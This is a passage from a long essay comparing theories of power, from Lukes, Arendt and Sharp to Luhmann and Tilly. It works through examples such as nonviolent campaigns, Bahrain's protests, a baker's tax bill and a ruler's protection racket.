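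Lukes answered that claims about real interests are open to evidence. The test is what people would choose if they were freer of the other party's power. He cited Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which compared American cities, including East Chicago and Gary, two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana that both had filthy air. East Chicago passed a law to control the pollution in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962. A single company, U.S. Steel, dominated Gary, and Crenson found that its reputation for power was enough to discourage people from raising the issue. The comparison gives some idea of what Gary's residents would have done with a less dominant employer. It is convincing partly because hardly anyone wants to breathe poisoned air, although some might accept it to keep their jobs.

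Most cases are harder to judge. Lukes and Haglund quote the writer Thomas Frank on his home state of Kansas, where working people voted for politicians whose policies, in his view, would ruin their livelihoods. Republicans also presented the repeal of the estate tax, a tax on large inheritances, as a way to help small farmers, though the very rich gained by far the most. A farmer who supported repeal because he thought his family would otherwise lose its land may have been wrong about a fact, and anyone can check who paid the tax. But a worker who votes for a candidate because of abortion may know how much income she is giving up. A critic who calls her misled must claim to know better than she does how much money should matter to her.

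The political scientist Adam Przeworski doubts that large numbers of people can stay deluded. In his view, workers consent to capitalism only as long as they can improve their material conditions within it. Lukes accepts that this is a large part of the explanation. He also reproduces a list by the sociologist Charles Tilly of reasons why people might put up with domination. They may be resisting in secret, getting enough in return, or pursuing something else they value, such as esteem, within the system that exploits them. Force or inertia may hold them in place, or they may lack the means to rebel. Only one reason on the list, that they do not know their true interests, describes the third face of power. Several of these reasons can apply at once, so a researcher cannot tell from people's quiet alone why they put up with domination.

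Lukes's original definition had a separate fault in excluding power that benefits the people subject to it. In 1974, he wrote that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. By this definition, an honest collector who can make all ten households pay for the levee exercises no power over them, because they gain by paying. Parsons had made the opposite exclusion by refusing to call a robber's threat power.

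In the 2005 edition, Lukes called the definition a mistake. He argued that power is a capacity, which its holder may never use, and that a person can be powerful by advancing other people's interests. He used the word "domination" only for power that works against the people subject to it. He also admitted that he had written as if each party had a single set of interests, when everyone has multiple interests that often conflict.

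This was a large concession to Parsons's side, and Read suggests why Lukes made it. People who overthrow an oppressive ruler need power over him, and to some extent over one another while they organise. If power always harms the people subject to it, a revolt can only replace one set of dominators with another.

### Who gains when collective power grows

Giddens changed his emphasis too. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), he wrote that power is "very definitely enablement as well as constraint" and is not inherently oppressive. He now criticised Bachrach and Baratz for treating power as zero-sum. Read agrees but finds the point too general to be much use, because a slave-owner also enables his slaves to do certain tasks. The important question is how far a given arrangement leaves people able to keep choosing and acting for themselves.

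Read's objections to Parsons come from the same concern. Suppose the ten households put three of them in charge of the levy. The three build the levee, then use the next year's levy to build a mill on their own land, which they say will benefit the whole village. The village can now hold back a river and grind its own grain, so its collective power has grown.

Parsons's theory explains that growth but not what share of it the other seven households received, and it would fit equally well if the three had inherited their positions. It also doesn't show whether the mill was a shared goal or a private one presented as public, which is Giddens's complaint. As Read notes, the sociologist Michael Mann used the theory to describe the first ancient states, which in Mann's account grew stronger while most of their subjects became worse off as a result.

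Read separates having power from receiving benefits, which matters for any claim that power is beneficial coordination. A slaveholder may feed his slaves well, but being fed gives them no power, because they depend on his decision to feed them. Likewise, the seven households could get cheap flour from the mill while having no say in how the three run it. But Read does not think that power grows only if everyone gains some. That standard would rule out almost every reform, including the abolition of slavery, which took power away from slaveholders.

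The Irish sociologist Mark Haugaard, who agrees with Parsons that power can grow for everyone, gives a partial answer to the objection about oligarchy. *Kleptocracy, authoritarianism and democracy as ideal types of political power* contrasts rulers who rely mainly on coercion with rulers who rely on a belief in their legitimacy. Haugaard puts both authoritarian and democratic rulers in the second group and says they differ in how they obtain that belief. If he is right, a theory of legitimate power ought to cover some oligarchies, because their subjects really accept them. But it then has to explain where that acceptance came from, as Giddens demanded in 1968. In *Power and social criticism*, Haugaard concedes that people often consent to power that a critic would want to condemn, and asks what standpoint the critic could condemn it from.

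### Losing an election without losing power

Haugaard's main example of power that grows for both sides is an election. In *Democracy, political power, and authority* (2010), he argues that democratic rules make conflict repeatable. A party that loses an election keeps its members and its right to campaign, and may win the next one, whereas a faction that loses an armed struggle may stay subordinate for good. Both the winning and losing parties therefore have reason to maintain the rules, and Haugaard concludes that these rules increase the total power in the political system.

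In an invented example, a party has just lost an election, and nine more will follow. It can accept the result or try to seize power by force. If the parties fight, the weaker one has a 30 percent chance of holding office for all nine terms, and the fighting harms each side as much as losing one term would. The weaker party can expect the equivalent of 0.3 × 9 − 1, or 1.7 terms. The table compares this with what the parties can expect from elections.

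| What the parties do | Weaker party | Stronger party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight for control of all nine terms | 1.7 | 5.3 | 7 |
| Hold elections, each of which the weaker party has a 40 percent chance of winning | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9 |
| Hold elections, each of which the weaker party has a 5 percent chance of winning | 0.45 | 8.55 | 9 |

With a 40 percent chance of winning each election, the weaker party does better by accepting defeat, and the stronger party does slightly better too. Each election is still zero-sum because only one party can hold office at a time, but both gain by not having to fight.

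Read considers this one of the most promising leads for a better theory of power, but he adds that the losers must have a real chance of winning later, which the right to vote and to nominate candidates does not guarantee. Where the same side always loses, he says, the claim that democracy increases everyone's power "becomes doubtful". The last row of the table shows the problem, because the total is still 9 but the weaker party can expect less than half a term and would do better to fight.

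Northern Ireland came close to this case. The Ulster Unionist Party won every election to the regional parliament from 1921 until Britain suspended that parliament in 1972. Irish nationalists, most of them Catholics, could vote and stand for seats but never formed a government. In the late 1960s, many Catholics turned to street protests over discrimination in housing, jobs and local voting, and within a few years some nationalists had taken up arms.

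## Arendt, Sharp and how far rulers depend on cooperation

In 1971, thousands of Catholic households in Northern Ireland stopped paying rent and local taxes to protest the imprisonment of suspects without trial. Catholics could not outvote the government, but the strikers were acting on an old idea that rulers are strong only while other people obey them. The government responded with a law that let it take the money from their wages and benefits. That response points to a difficulty with the idea, since officials and employers were still willing to collect the money.

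Étienne de La Boétie wrote *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* around 1548, while still in his teens. In it he asked why a million people put up with a tyrant who has only two eyes and two hands. He argued that the tyrant relies on other subjects to spy on them and beat them, so nobody needs to attack him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote, predicting that the tyrant would then fall like a huge statue that has lost its pedestal.

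La Boétie thought people go on serving a tyrant because of custom and profit. The first generation submits to force, but their children have never known anything else and think their condition natural. As for profit, five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred more profit under these six, and the six hundred give six thousand others control of provinces and money. La Boétie concluded that almost as many people gain from the tyranny as would prefer to be free.

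The second explanation makes his advice harder to follow, because people who profit from the tyrant have a reason to punish anyone who resolves to serve no more. A peasant who refuses alone is in the same position as a household that pays for the levee alone, since he risks punishment and the tyranny continues.

Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that rulers have only opinion to support them, because the governed are always stronger. He thought this was true even of military despots. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his soldiers by their opinion. Hume used "opinion" mainly to mean the belief that a government is useful or has a right to rule. He considered fear secondary, because one man's strength "can reach but a small way" and people fear a tyrant only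 if they think others will obey him.

Hume's sultan shows what rulers need more accurately than La Boétie's statue does. Like Weber's ruler with his bodyguards, the sultan can rule with the willing support of a small minority if everyone else fears that minority.

### Arendt on power and violence

By the late 1960s, many student radicals agreed with Mao Zedong that power grows out of the barrel of a gun. In *On Violence*, Arendt (1970) thought that political writers from left to right had made the same mistake by equating power with getting others to obey. If they were right, it would be hard to say how a policeman's order differs from a gunman's.

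Arendt holds that a group has power when its members act together, and only for as long as they keep together. In the extreme case, everyone acts together against one person. To say that a man is "in power" means that a number of people have empowered him to act in their name. Violence depends instead on instruments, which multiply one person's strength and, in the extreme case, let one person act against everyone. A robber with a knife gets more reliable obedience than any law, although nobody supports him.

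Arendt's main evidence was revolution. Governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, yet some revolutions succeed, because the advantage lasts only while soldiers and police are prepared to use the weapons. In Hungary in 1956, she wrote, the arms changed hands within a few hours. During the French student revolt of May 1968, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see his generals. Arendt pointed out that he would not have had to leave Paris if he could simply have commanded them. He needed their support, and he got it by making concessions.

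Power in Arendt's sense can harm the people it affects. She wrote that a majority with no constitution to restrain it can suppress minorities and stifle dissent without any violence. She also thought that slaveholders, though always outnumbered by their slaves, stayed in control because they were organised and stood by one another. The masters' cooperation gave them power in her sense, which fits the coordination view, but they used that power to coerce their slaves, which fits the coercion view.

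Arendt concluded that no government has ever relied on violence alone, since even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She wrote that only robot soldiers could overturn power's advantage over violence, because they would eliminate the human factor and might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969), an earlier version of the same essay, cited a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years.

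Arendt wrote that robots could let one man destroy people, which is a narrower claim than saying they would let him govern. To govern, he would also need to get people to farm, keep accounts or repair a levee.

Arendt thought that people who act together can still lose. She saw the 1968 confrontation between Soviet tanks and unarmed Czechoslovaks as a clash between violence and power in nearly pure form, and wrote that the outcome of such a clash is hardly in doubt. Gandhi's strategy succeeded against Britain, but she expected that against Stalin or Hitler it would have ended in "massacre and submission". In her view, violence can destroy power but never create it, so a government that replaces power with violence may win but becomes weaker.

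### Objections from Habermas and Read

Habermas gave his fullest response in *Hannah Arendt's Communications Concept of Power* (1977). He agreed with Arendt that people generate power by talking and reaching a common understanding. But he argued that politicians also compete for power and use it strategically, each trying to get the better of the others, and that Arendt had left most of this struggle out of politics when she explained where power comes from. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Habermas on Arendt's Conception of Power* (2013) similarly says he valued her emphasis on the origin of power rather than the means of employing it.

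Habermas also objected, much as Lukes had to Dahl, that institutions can block communication without anyone noticing, so that people sincerely agree to arrangements they would reject if they could discuss them freely. Arendt could not tell such an agreement from a sound one, because she treated shared opinion as the basis of power and did not ask how people came to share it.

Some of Arendt's readers think Habermas made her views too similar to his own. Kenney (1991) argues in *Habermas y el concepto de poder en la obra de Arendt* that his interpretation rests on basic misunderstandings of her concept of power. Read says Arendt did not care whether citizens agree about policy, only that they see themselves as one people with a shared public life in which they can pursue conflicting goals. As the philosopher Jeffrey Flynn explains, Habermas later argued that all political power derives from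 the "communicative power" of citizens, a concept he borrowed from Arendt and reworked.

Read himself objects that Arendt contradicts herself. She calls power and violence opposites and says that where one rules absolutely, the other is absent, but she also says that they usually appear together. She credits the Vietnamese guerrillas' success to their power, although they were fighting a war, and she calls the totalitarian ruler's secret police his "power basis", although their work is violence. Read also thinks she treats power as either present or absent, with no degrees.

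That last criticism is too strong, because Arendt writes of the Soviet government's "shrinking power" and calls tyranny the least powerful form of government. The contradiction is partly a matter of wording. The philosopher Richard Bernstein defends her in *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power* (2011), replying that two things can be distinct in concept and still occur together. His reply supports the distinction between power and violence but doesn't justify calling them "opposites", because the secret police act together to torture people, and the better they cooperate, the more violence they can carry out. Arendt's examples support the more modest claim that anyone who wants to use violence on a large scale must first get a group of people to act together.

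### How Sharp thought refusal stops a government

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a practical theory in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), which lists 198 methods of protest and refusal. *How Nonviolent Struggle Works* (2013), an abridgement that Jaime González Bernal prepared and Sharp revised, contrasts two views of power. On the "monolithic" view, people depend on their government, whose power comes from the few at the top and lasts by itself. On Sharp's "social" view, the government depends on the people, whose cooperation continually renews its power.

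Sharp listed six sources of a ruler's power:

- authority, meaning people's voluntary acceptance of the ruler's right to command
- the number of people who obey and help
- their skills and knowledge
- habits and beliefs that favour obedience
- control of property, money, transport and communications
- sanctions

Each source depends on people who can withhold it. Sharp argued that this is true even of sanctions, which are meant for people who refuse, because a ruler needs some subjects to obey before he can punish others. The punishment must then change what the others do, and it may not. Governments usually imprison people for having disobeyed, which does not get the original order carried out, just as jailing striking miners does not produce coal. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the introduction to the 1973 book, made the same point, writing that violence cannot make people perform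 and "can only make it hurt if they don't".

Germany's Kapp Putsch of March 1920 shows how a refusal to cooperate can bring down a ruler. Right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The unions called a general strike, which stopped the trains and cut off gas and electricity. Senior civil servants would not take Kapp's orders, and officials at the central bank refused to pay him any money. Kapp still had soldiers in the streets, but he could not run the country, and he gave up after four days.

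Sharp thought such campaigns could succeed in four ways. The opponents may come to agree with the resisters, which he considered the rarest outcome. They may give way because compromise would harm them less than carrying on. They may still be unwilling to concede but no longer have enough people to carry out their orders, as happened to Kapp. Or their government may fall apart. Repression sometimes speeds this up, because violence against people who do not fight back can turn the rulers' own supporters against them, an effect Sharp called political jiu-jitsu.

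People obey for many reasons, some easier to change than others. According to Brian Martin's *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), Sharp's list includes habit, fear of punishment, moral obligation, self-interest, identification with the ruler, indifference and lack of confidence. Martin values the theory as a guide for activists but thinks it divides society too neatly into rulers and subjects. An employee may answer to her manager and also have authority over a junior colleague. A stable bureaucracy or market gives most people some reason to keep it going.

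Another weakness of Sharp's theory is that a ruler may depend on people other than those he harms. Sharp wrote that subjects control a ruler most where he depends on them most, so their control weakens as his dependence on them falls. Suppose the ruler on the riverbank finds silver in the hills and hires miners and guards from another valley. The ten households can refuse to pay, but he no longer needs their payments. If he wants their land, their refusal to work for him may even suit him. Sharp says in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that all rulers depend on the cooperation of the population and of society's institutions. This is more plausible if "the population" means some group of people than if it means the people who are suffering.

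### Campaigns since 1900

Sharp's many examples cannot show how often refusal works. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tried to measure this in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), using 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. About a third were mainly nonviolent. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as successful if it fully achieved its stated goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By that standard, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

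They attributed most of the difference to the number of participants. Far more people will join a strike or a march than a guerrilla band, and a large crowd is likely to include relatives and neighbours of the police. Soldiers or police refused orders or changed sides in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns, and campaigns that won over security forces were much more likely to succeed.

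Bangladesh followed the same pattern in the summer of 2024, when police and other forces killed hundreds of people during protests against the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. Reuters reported that the army's generals then decided not to fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. The police kept shooting but could not keep her in power, and she fled the country the day after the generals' decision.

Soldiers also desert governments that they expect to fall, so if a campaign is already winning, the defections may be a result of its success. They still matter, since a government can't easily recover once its army has left, but their correlation with success probably overstates how often they cause it.

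Nonviolent campaigns have since become much less successful. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that their success rate reached 65 percent in the 1990s and fell below 34 percent in the 2010s. The table gives the rates from the original study and from Chenoweth's later, longer list of more than 600 campaigns.

| Years | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
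|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900 to 2019 | just over 50% | 26% |
| 2010 to 2019 | under 34% | 8% |

The decline seems to have continued. In September 2022, the *New York Times* journalist Max Fisher used Chenoweth's newer data to put the recent success rate of mass protest movements at about one in six. That figure covers only a couple of years, and some of the movements it counts had not finished.

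Violent campaigns also became less successful, so governments have probably become better at defeating challengers of every kind. Chenoweth also found that nonviolent campaigns had shrunk, with average peak participation falling from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent in the 2010s. They had also come to rely more on street demonstrations and less on strikes. This matters for Sharp's theory because people who demonstrate but keep going to work have withdrawn very little cooperation.

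### Disputes over the data

Much of the criticism concerns what counts as nonviolent. Chenoweth and Stephan classified each campaign by its main method, so a mostly peaceful movement could include riots. They counted the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79 as a nonviolent success because strikes and huge marches did most to bring down the Shah, although armed groups fought his remaining troops in the final days. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), studied 103 non-democracies between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots were associated with political liberalisation. Alexei Anisin argued in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) that the original list omitted relevant campaigns, and that movements using unarmed violence did at least as well as strictly peaceful ones.

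These findings weaken the case for strict nonviolence more than they weaken Sharp's theory of power. A crowd throwing stones can't defeat an army in battle, so if the government falls, it is usually because somebody stopped carrying out its orders.

A more serious problem is that campaigns do not choose their methods at random. The African National Congress took up arms in South Africa after decades of peaceful protest had failed and the government had banned the organization. If groups turn to violence mainly where peaceful methods have already failed, violent campaigns face harder opponents on average, and would do worse even if the two methods worked equally well. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to correct for this by adjusting for each government's repressiveness and strength, and found that nonviolent campaigns kept their advantage. But no such adjustment can account for everything an opposition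 knows about its government.

The list also includes only campaigns that grew large enough for historians to notice. Chenoweth and Stephan required at least 1,000 participants for a nonviolent campaign and 1,000 battle deaths for a violent one. This leaves out small failures of both kinds, and it is hard to say which success rate that inflates more.

### Terror and loyal enforcers

The missing cases matter most for the claim that rulers survive through fear. If police arrest people as soon as they start to organise, no campaign forms, so a government that rules successfully by terror may not appear in the data. The 323 campaigns therefore don't measure how often fear prevents one from starting.

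Arendt thought terror prevents resistance by isolating people from one another, which informers achieve because anyone might be one. A worker who cannot safely complain to the man beside him cannot find out whether others would join a strike. She thought terror was the best safeguard against rebellion but eventually harms the government too, as when Stalin's police turned on his own supporters. She believed his officials relaxed the terror after his death because they feared it would paralyse the country. That would be a limit on terror, but Stalin still ruled for about a quarter of a century and died in office.

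Less extreme governments can also survive mass refusal if their enforcers have little in common with the people refusing. Chenoweth once observed that no campaign had failed after 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak, but later identified Bahrain as an exception. Bahrain had fewer than 600,000 citizens in 2011, when more than 100,000 people joined the protests. Most of the protesters were Shia Muslims, while the royal family and most of the security forces were Sunni, and many of the police came from abroad. The police and army stayed loyal, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent more forces, and the monarchy survived.

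Bahrain's rulers depended on cooperation as much as Kapp did, but they could get it from people the protesters had little chance of persuading. Force alone cannot keep a ruler in place, because other people have to use it and he cannot compel all of them by himself. But a loyal minority can keep most of a population obedient through fear. Fear of the majority's revenge may be enough to keep that minority loyal. Soldiers may also obey simply because each expects the others to.

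## Luhmann's account of power as communication, from 1969

Niklas Luhmann was more interested in ordinary obedience than in strikes and coups, where many people stop obeying at once. A baker obeys in this ordinary way when she gets a letter from a tax official she has never met and pays what it demands. Luhmann had been a civil servant before he studied with Parsons at Harvard in the early 1960s. He worked on his own theory of power from 1969 until his death in 1998.

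Luhmann began by attacking what he called the classical theory of power, which covered most earlier work. Mile (2021), in *How to Conceptualise Power?*, counts eight objections, several of them about causes. The American social scientist Herbert Simon had proposed that "A has power over B" means "A's behaviour causes B's behaviour". Luhmann replied that every action has countless causes, so anyone who names one as the cause is ignoring the rest. The baker may pay because of the letter, but also because her accountant filled in the form or because her parents always paid.

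Dahl's formula partly escapes this objection, because it measures only how much difference the letter makes. Luhmann's break with Dahl was also only partial. As Guzzini (2001) points out in *Another sociology for IR?*, Luhmann accepted Dahl's comparison of power with causation in his 1975 book *Macht* ("Power"), though he wanted to use it more abstractly.

Luhmann also denied that power is a possession. In its description of *Power in the System*, a manuscript he wrote in 1969, his publisher Suhrkamp compares seeing power as a possession to treating it like a refrigerator or a second-hand car. Luhmann agreed with Parsons that power is not zero-sum, since a country's civil service can become more powerful without its parliament losing any power.

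### What Luhmann kept from Parsons and what he dropped

Luhmann kept the idea that power is a generalized medium like money. He thought people have little reason to go along with what strangers want, and that such media solve this problem, which grows with the size and complexity of a society. A shopkeeper hands her goods to a stranger because he has money, and a chemist accepts a stranger's result because she takes it to be true. Power likewise gives people a reason to follow a stranger's commands. According to Zakošek's *Teorija moći Niklasa Luhmanna*, Luhmann also built on Deutsch and the political scientist David Easton, and implicitly rejected every approach that starts by defining power as domination.

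Luhmann's account of power leaves out the shared values that Parsons's relied on. Christian Morgner and Michael King, who introduce the 2017 English edition of Luhmann's *Trust and Power*, say he objected to Parsons's assumption that values and norms hold a society together from the start. Parsons thought a tax office has power over a baker only if she has a legitimate obligation to pay, justified by common goals. In Luhmann's account, the office has power over her if she pays, even if she thinks the tax unjust and the goals foolish.

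This change lets Luhmann describe an unpopular government as powerful, which Parsons could not easily do. It also avoids part of Giddens's criticism of Parsons, because Luhmann's account does not require people in a society to share goals.

### A tax bill that neither side wants to enforce

For Luhmann, one party has power over another when the second takes the first's decision as the premise for its own. This happens because both want to avoid a sanction, which Luhmann calls an "avoidance alternative", and the weaker party wants to avoid it more.

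Suppose the baker gets a bill for 1,000. If she does not pay, the tax office can settle the debt by seizing her delivery van, which is worth 1,600 to her. The van would sell for 1,200 at auction, and seizing and selling it would cost the office 500.

| What happens | Baker | Tax office |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| She ignores the bill and the office gives up | 0 | 0 |
| She ignores the bill and the office seizes the van | −1,600 | 700 |

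A seizure would leave the office 300 worse off than payment would, and the baker 600 worse off. Both would rather avoid it, but she has more to lose, so she pays. She also treats the bill as a premise of her other decisions, such as whether she can afford a new oven this year. If she were about to close the bakery and the van were worth only 800 to her, she would rather lose it than pay, and the office would have no power over her.

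Luhmann's condition is not quite enough by itself. Suppose the van is worth 3,000 to the baker, but a seizure would cost the office 1,300. She still has more to lose than the office does, 2,000 against 1,100. But the office would lose 100 by seizing the van and nothing by giving up, so she may guess that it will give up. It might seize the van anyway to keep other people paying.

Suppose the baker ignores the bill and the office sends bailiffs. Luhmann thought that carrying out a threat shows that power has failed, because the threat was supposed to secure obedience without being carried out. In *Power (Macht)*, an entry in the dictionary *Unlocking Luhmann*, Claudio Baraldi gives the example of Iraq, which did not withdraw from Kuwait despite a United Nations ultimatum. The UN would have had power over Iraq only if Iraq had obeyed. The coalition that drove the Iraqi army out had overwhelming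 force, which Luhmann distinguished from power.

The difference matters in practice because compulsion is hard work. As Mile explains, those who compel must take over decisions that the other person would otherwise have made. A baker who pays decides for herself whether to bake more bread or put off buying the oven. If she doesn't pay, bailiffs have to find her van, tow it away and look for a buyer.

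A seizure may still preserve the office's power over other people, since the baker's neighbours may pay more promptly after seeing the tow truck. Baraldi writes in *Power (Macht)* that even when someone uses physical force, power depends on how that force affects people's willingness to accept what they are told. Enforcement therefore shows only that power has failed over the person who refused.

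Luhmann's definition also requires that the weaker party could have refused. If an employer deducts tax from wages before paying them, the employee has nothing to decide, so the tax office has power over the employer rather than the employee. The government of Northern Ireland used a similar method against the rent strikers of 1971.

### Police, law and chains of officials

The baker may never think about the police, but they would come if she barred the door to the bailiffs. Luhmann believed the state rests on its control of superior physical force. According to Mile, Luhmann thought force suited this role because a government can threaten it to back almost any demand, it works fairly reliably whatever a person's motives for resisting, and officials can follow rules in deciding when to use it.

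In Morgner and King's account, Luhmann places violence in the past, when somebody won control of the territory and set up the first rules, and in the future, when force will be used against anyone who breaks them. In between, people deal with rules and deadlines.

Law makes this possible. If the baker knew only that the tax office was stronger than she was, she would have no reason to accept her position and might as well fight. Law distinguishes legal demands from illegal ones, so she can check whether the bill is lawful and appeal if it is not. The clerk who signed it does not have to be stronger than she is.

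People also rely on other signs of who would win, because nobody can work out both sides' alternatives every time a letter arrives. Guzzini says Luhmann called these signs substitutes for power and counted rank, past events and contracts among them. The baker may pay simply because the office seized a van from her neighbour last year.

With offices and law in place, power can pass along a chain of people. Parliament sets the tax rate, a minister tells the tax office to collect it, a manager assigns the files, and a clerk writes to the baker. One decision in parliament leads to thousands of letters, and each person in the chain has power over the next. Inside the tax office, the ultimate sanction is dismissal. Luhmann thought dismissal was too crude for everyday use, and that managers therefore rely more on their control over promotions.

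Longer chains also give subordinates power over their superiors. The minister cannot read 100,000 tax files and depends on clerks to say which bakers can pay. A clerk who dislikes a new rule may apply it slowly or warn that it will not work, and the minister may drop it. Luhmann therefore held that when superiors and subordinates work more closely together, both can gain power over each other. He worried less about officials abusing their power than about organisations producing a lot of power that nobody could use, because so many people could block decisions.

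Outsiders tend to miss this and assume the person at the top is in control. Luhmann thought their mistake gives that person some real power. A minister who threatens to resign can frighten her own officials, because her departure would show the public that the ministry is divided.

People may attribute more power to someone than that person could enforce, and Luhmann compared this gap to bank credit. Suppose the tax office sends 1,000 bills like the baker's but can seize only 50 vans a year. If 50 people or fewer refuse to pay, it can seize a van from each of them. If 80 refuse and it chooses among them at random, each has a 62.5 percent chance of losing a van worth 1,600. The average loss is then 1,000, the same as the bill. If more than 80 refuse, refusing costs less on average than paying.

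An office that demanded money only from the 50 people it could force to pay would waste most of its power, which Luhmann called deflation. If it relied too heavily on its reputation, it would cause inflation, and one public failure could then reveal that it could not back up its demands.

Luhmann's theory supports the coercion view in that the baker pays her taxes to avoid losing her van. But a government that has to keep seizing vans is losing power, which is close to what Arendt thought about violence. Unlike Arendt's citizens, who act together because they support something, Luhmann's taxpayers can pay for a road when the only thing they agree on is wanting to keep their vans.

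### Whether power needs a threat

The Danish sociologist Christian Borch, drawing on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, argues in *Systemic Power* (2005) that Luhmann was wrong to tie power to negative sanctions. Foucault understood power as guiding how other people behave, and threats are only one way of doing that. A tax office could change what the baker does without threatening her, by offering her a discount for paying early or telling her that nine out of ten of her neighbours have already paid.

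Guzzini reports that Luhmann thought that if rewards like the discount counted as power, it would be impossible to tell power from money or love. Luhmann also argued that rewards turn into threats once people depend on them. If the baker has had the discount for ten years and plans her spending around it, the office can threaten to take it away. Employers can threaten their staff in the same way, as can anyone who provides regular help in a welfare state. Luhmann considered this kind of power politically dangerous because it is spread among many people, hard to control, and more useful for blocking things than for getting them done.

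Luhmann would have used the word "influence" for the effect of the letter about the neighbours. In Mile's summary, Luhmann thought that people often go along with something because others do, and that power can develop from this. So his disagreement with Borch is partly about terminology.

But Luhmann's definition doesn't easily account for people who never consider refusing. Guzzini says that Luhmann, like Lukes, accepted that power can prevent people from forming a wish. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the weaker party obeys to avoid a sanction, because a baker who has never imagined not paying isn't trying to avoid one.

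### Whether power belongs only to politics

In 1975, Luhmann wrote that power occurs wherever people communicate, because they can always take into account that they might harm one another. He later saw society as a set of systems that each reproduce themselves and work by their own distinctions, such as true and untrue in science or government and opposition in politics. In this later theory, power belongs to politics as money belongs to the economy, and politics does not stand above the other systems.

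Guzzini thinks Luhmann could have made either change without playing down power, but that together they leave power with very little importance. Suppose a car company tells the finance minister that it will move 2,000 jobs abroad unless she cuts its taxes, and she cuts them. This looks like power by Luhmann's own definition, since both want to avoid the move and the minister wants to avoid it more. His later theory makes it harder to say what the company has. Luhmann's answer, according to *Power (Macht)*, is that power can occur outside politics but cannot keep reproducing itself there as it does in politics. That may be true of a single threat, but a large employer can repeat the same threat every year.

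Guzzini worries mainly about the theory's political effects. Following the political theorist William Connolly, he argues that saying someone has power implies that things could be different and that the person has to justify how they are. A theory that finds power only in politics therefore discourages people from questioning what companies do, and Guzzini compares it to Margaret Thatcher's slogan that "there is no alternative". Morgner and King say Luhmann stayed out of political disputes to protect his position as a social scientist. That explains why he did not criticise the car company, but does not justify a definition that makes the company's threat hard to describe.

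Guzzini also doubts that violence is always the ultimate threat. Nuclear warheads, for example, do little to influence interest rates. During the détente of the 1970s, he argues, Soviet governments preferred to treat their relationship with the West as a military one, because they would have looked weaker in an economic contest. Luhmann partly accepted this point when he wrote that force alone does not adequately explain power in a welfare state.

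### Who gains

Luhmann would find it as hard as Parsons to answer Read's question of who gains when power grows. He said that superiors and subordinates in an organisation can both gain power, but the baker is neither. Luhmann also distrusted the idea of "real interests", because it depends on disputed beliefs about human nature.

Luhmann came closest to an answer when he said that people should stop looking for a ruling class. He argued that leaders in modern societies have power because of the posts they hold rather than the families they come from, and that a shared background no longer makes them act together. Mills would have agreed about the posts, but he and Luhmann disagree about whether the people who hold them act together. That is an empirical question that Luhmann's theory cannot settle.

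Luhmann's theory also doesn't cover how tax money is spent. A baker may get the same letter and pay on the same day for the same reason, whether her taxes repair the road outside her shop or pay for a minister's villa.

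## Rulers who take and rulers who provide

A minister who could spend the baker's taxes on his villa may repair her road instead because he expects to gain from it himself. Since the 1980s, several sociologists and economists have tried to explain government services this way, without assuming that rulers are kind or that their subjects agreed to anything. They disagree about whether rulers began by taking or by providing. Later researchers have looked for evidence in places such as modern Congo and ancient Iraq.

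### Government as a protection racket

*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) is a well-known statement of the coercion view. Tilly defines a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it, like a gangster who takes money from shopkeepers for not burning down their shops. He considers someone who shields others from a danger he does not control a legitimate protector, especially if he charges no more than his competitors. Tilly argues that many governments operate much like racketeers, because they provoke or invent the foreign threats they offer protection from, and because their own taxes and police are often the largest danger to their citizens' livelihoods.

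He had in mind Europe after about 1500, when kings, lords, pirates and bandits all used violence to get what they wanted and often worked for one another. Kings hired bandits to raid their enemies, and soldiers they no longer paid went back to robbery. A king couldn't fight a war without his lords' private armies, but those armies could turn on him. So the Tudors in England and Cardinal Richelieu in France tore down the castles of powerful lords and broke up their private armies.

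Tilly thought that states were built mainly through rulers' search for money to fight wars. He divided what states do with organised violence into four activities: fighting rivals abroad, eliminating rivals at home, protecting supporters from their enemies, and extracting the means to do the other three. Each left an organisation behind, such as an army, a police force, a court or a tax office. In 1522, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris to continue a war. By 1715, after many more wars, the royal debt was about 3 billion francs, or roughly eighteen years of revenue. According to Tilly, these rulers wanted to defeat their competitors and had no plan to create a national state.

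Tilly borrowed arithmetic from the economic historian Frederic Lane to show who gained. Suppose a prince can hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects obedient for 50 million pounds a year, and collects 75 million in taxes. The remaining 25 million is his tribute. A merchant may gain too. If he pays his prince 10 pounds for safe access to foreign markets while a competitor pays a less efficient prince 15, he has a 5-pound advantage, which Lane called protection rent. The prince can increase that advantage by attacking the competitor's ships, so subjects may benefit from a racket whose main victims live abroad. Read finds a similar idea in Machiavelli, who thought the Senate and people of Rome could both gain power only by conquering someone else.

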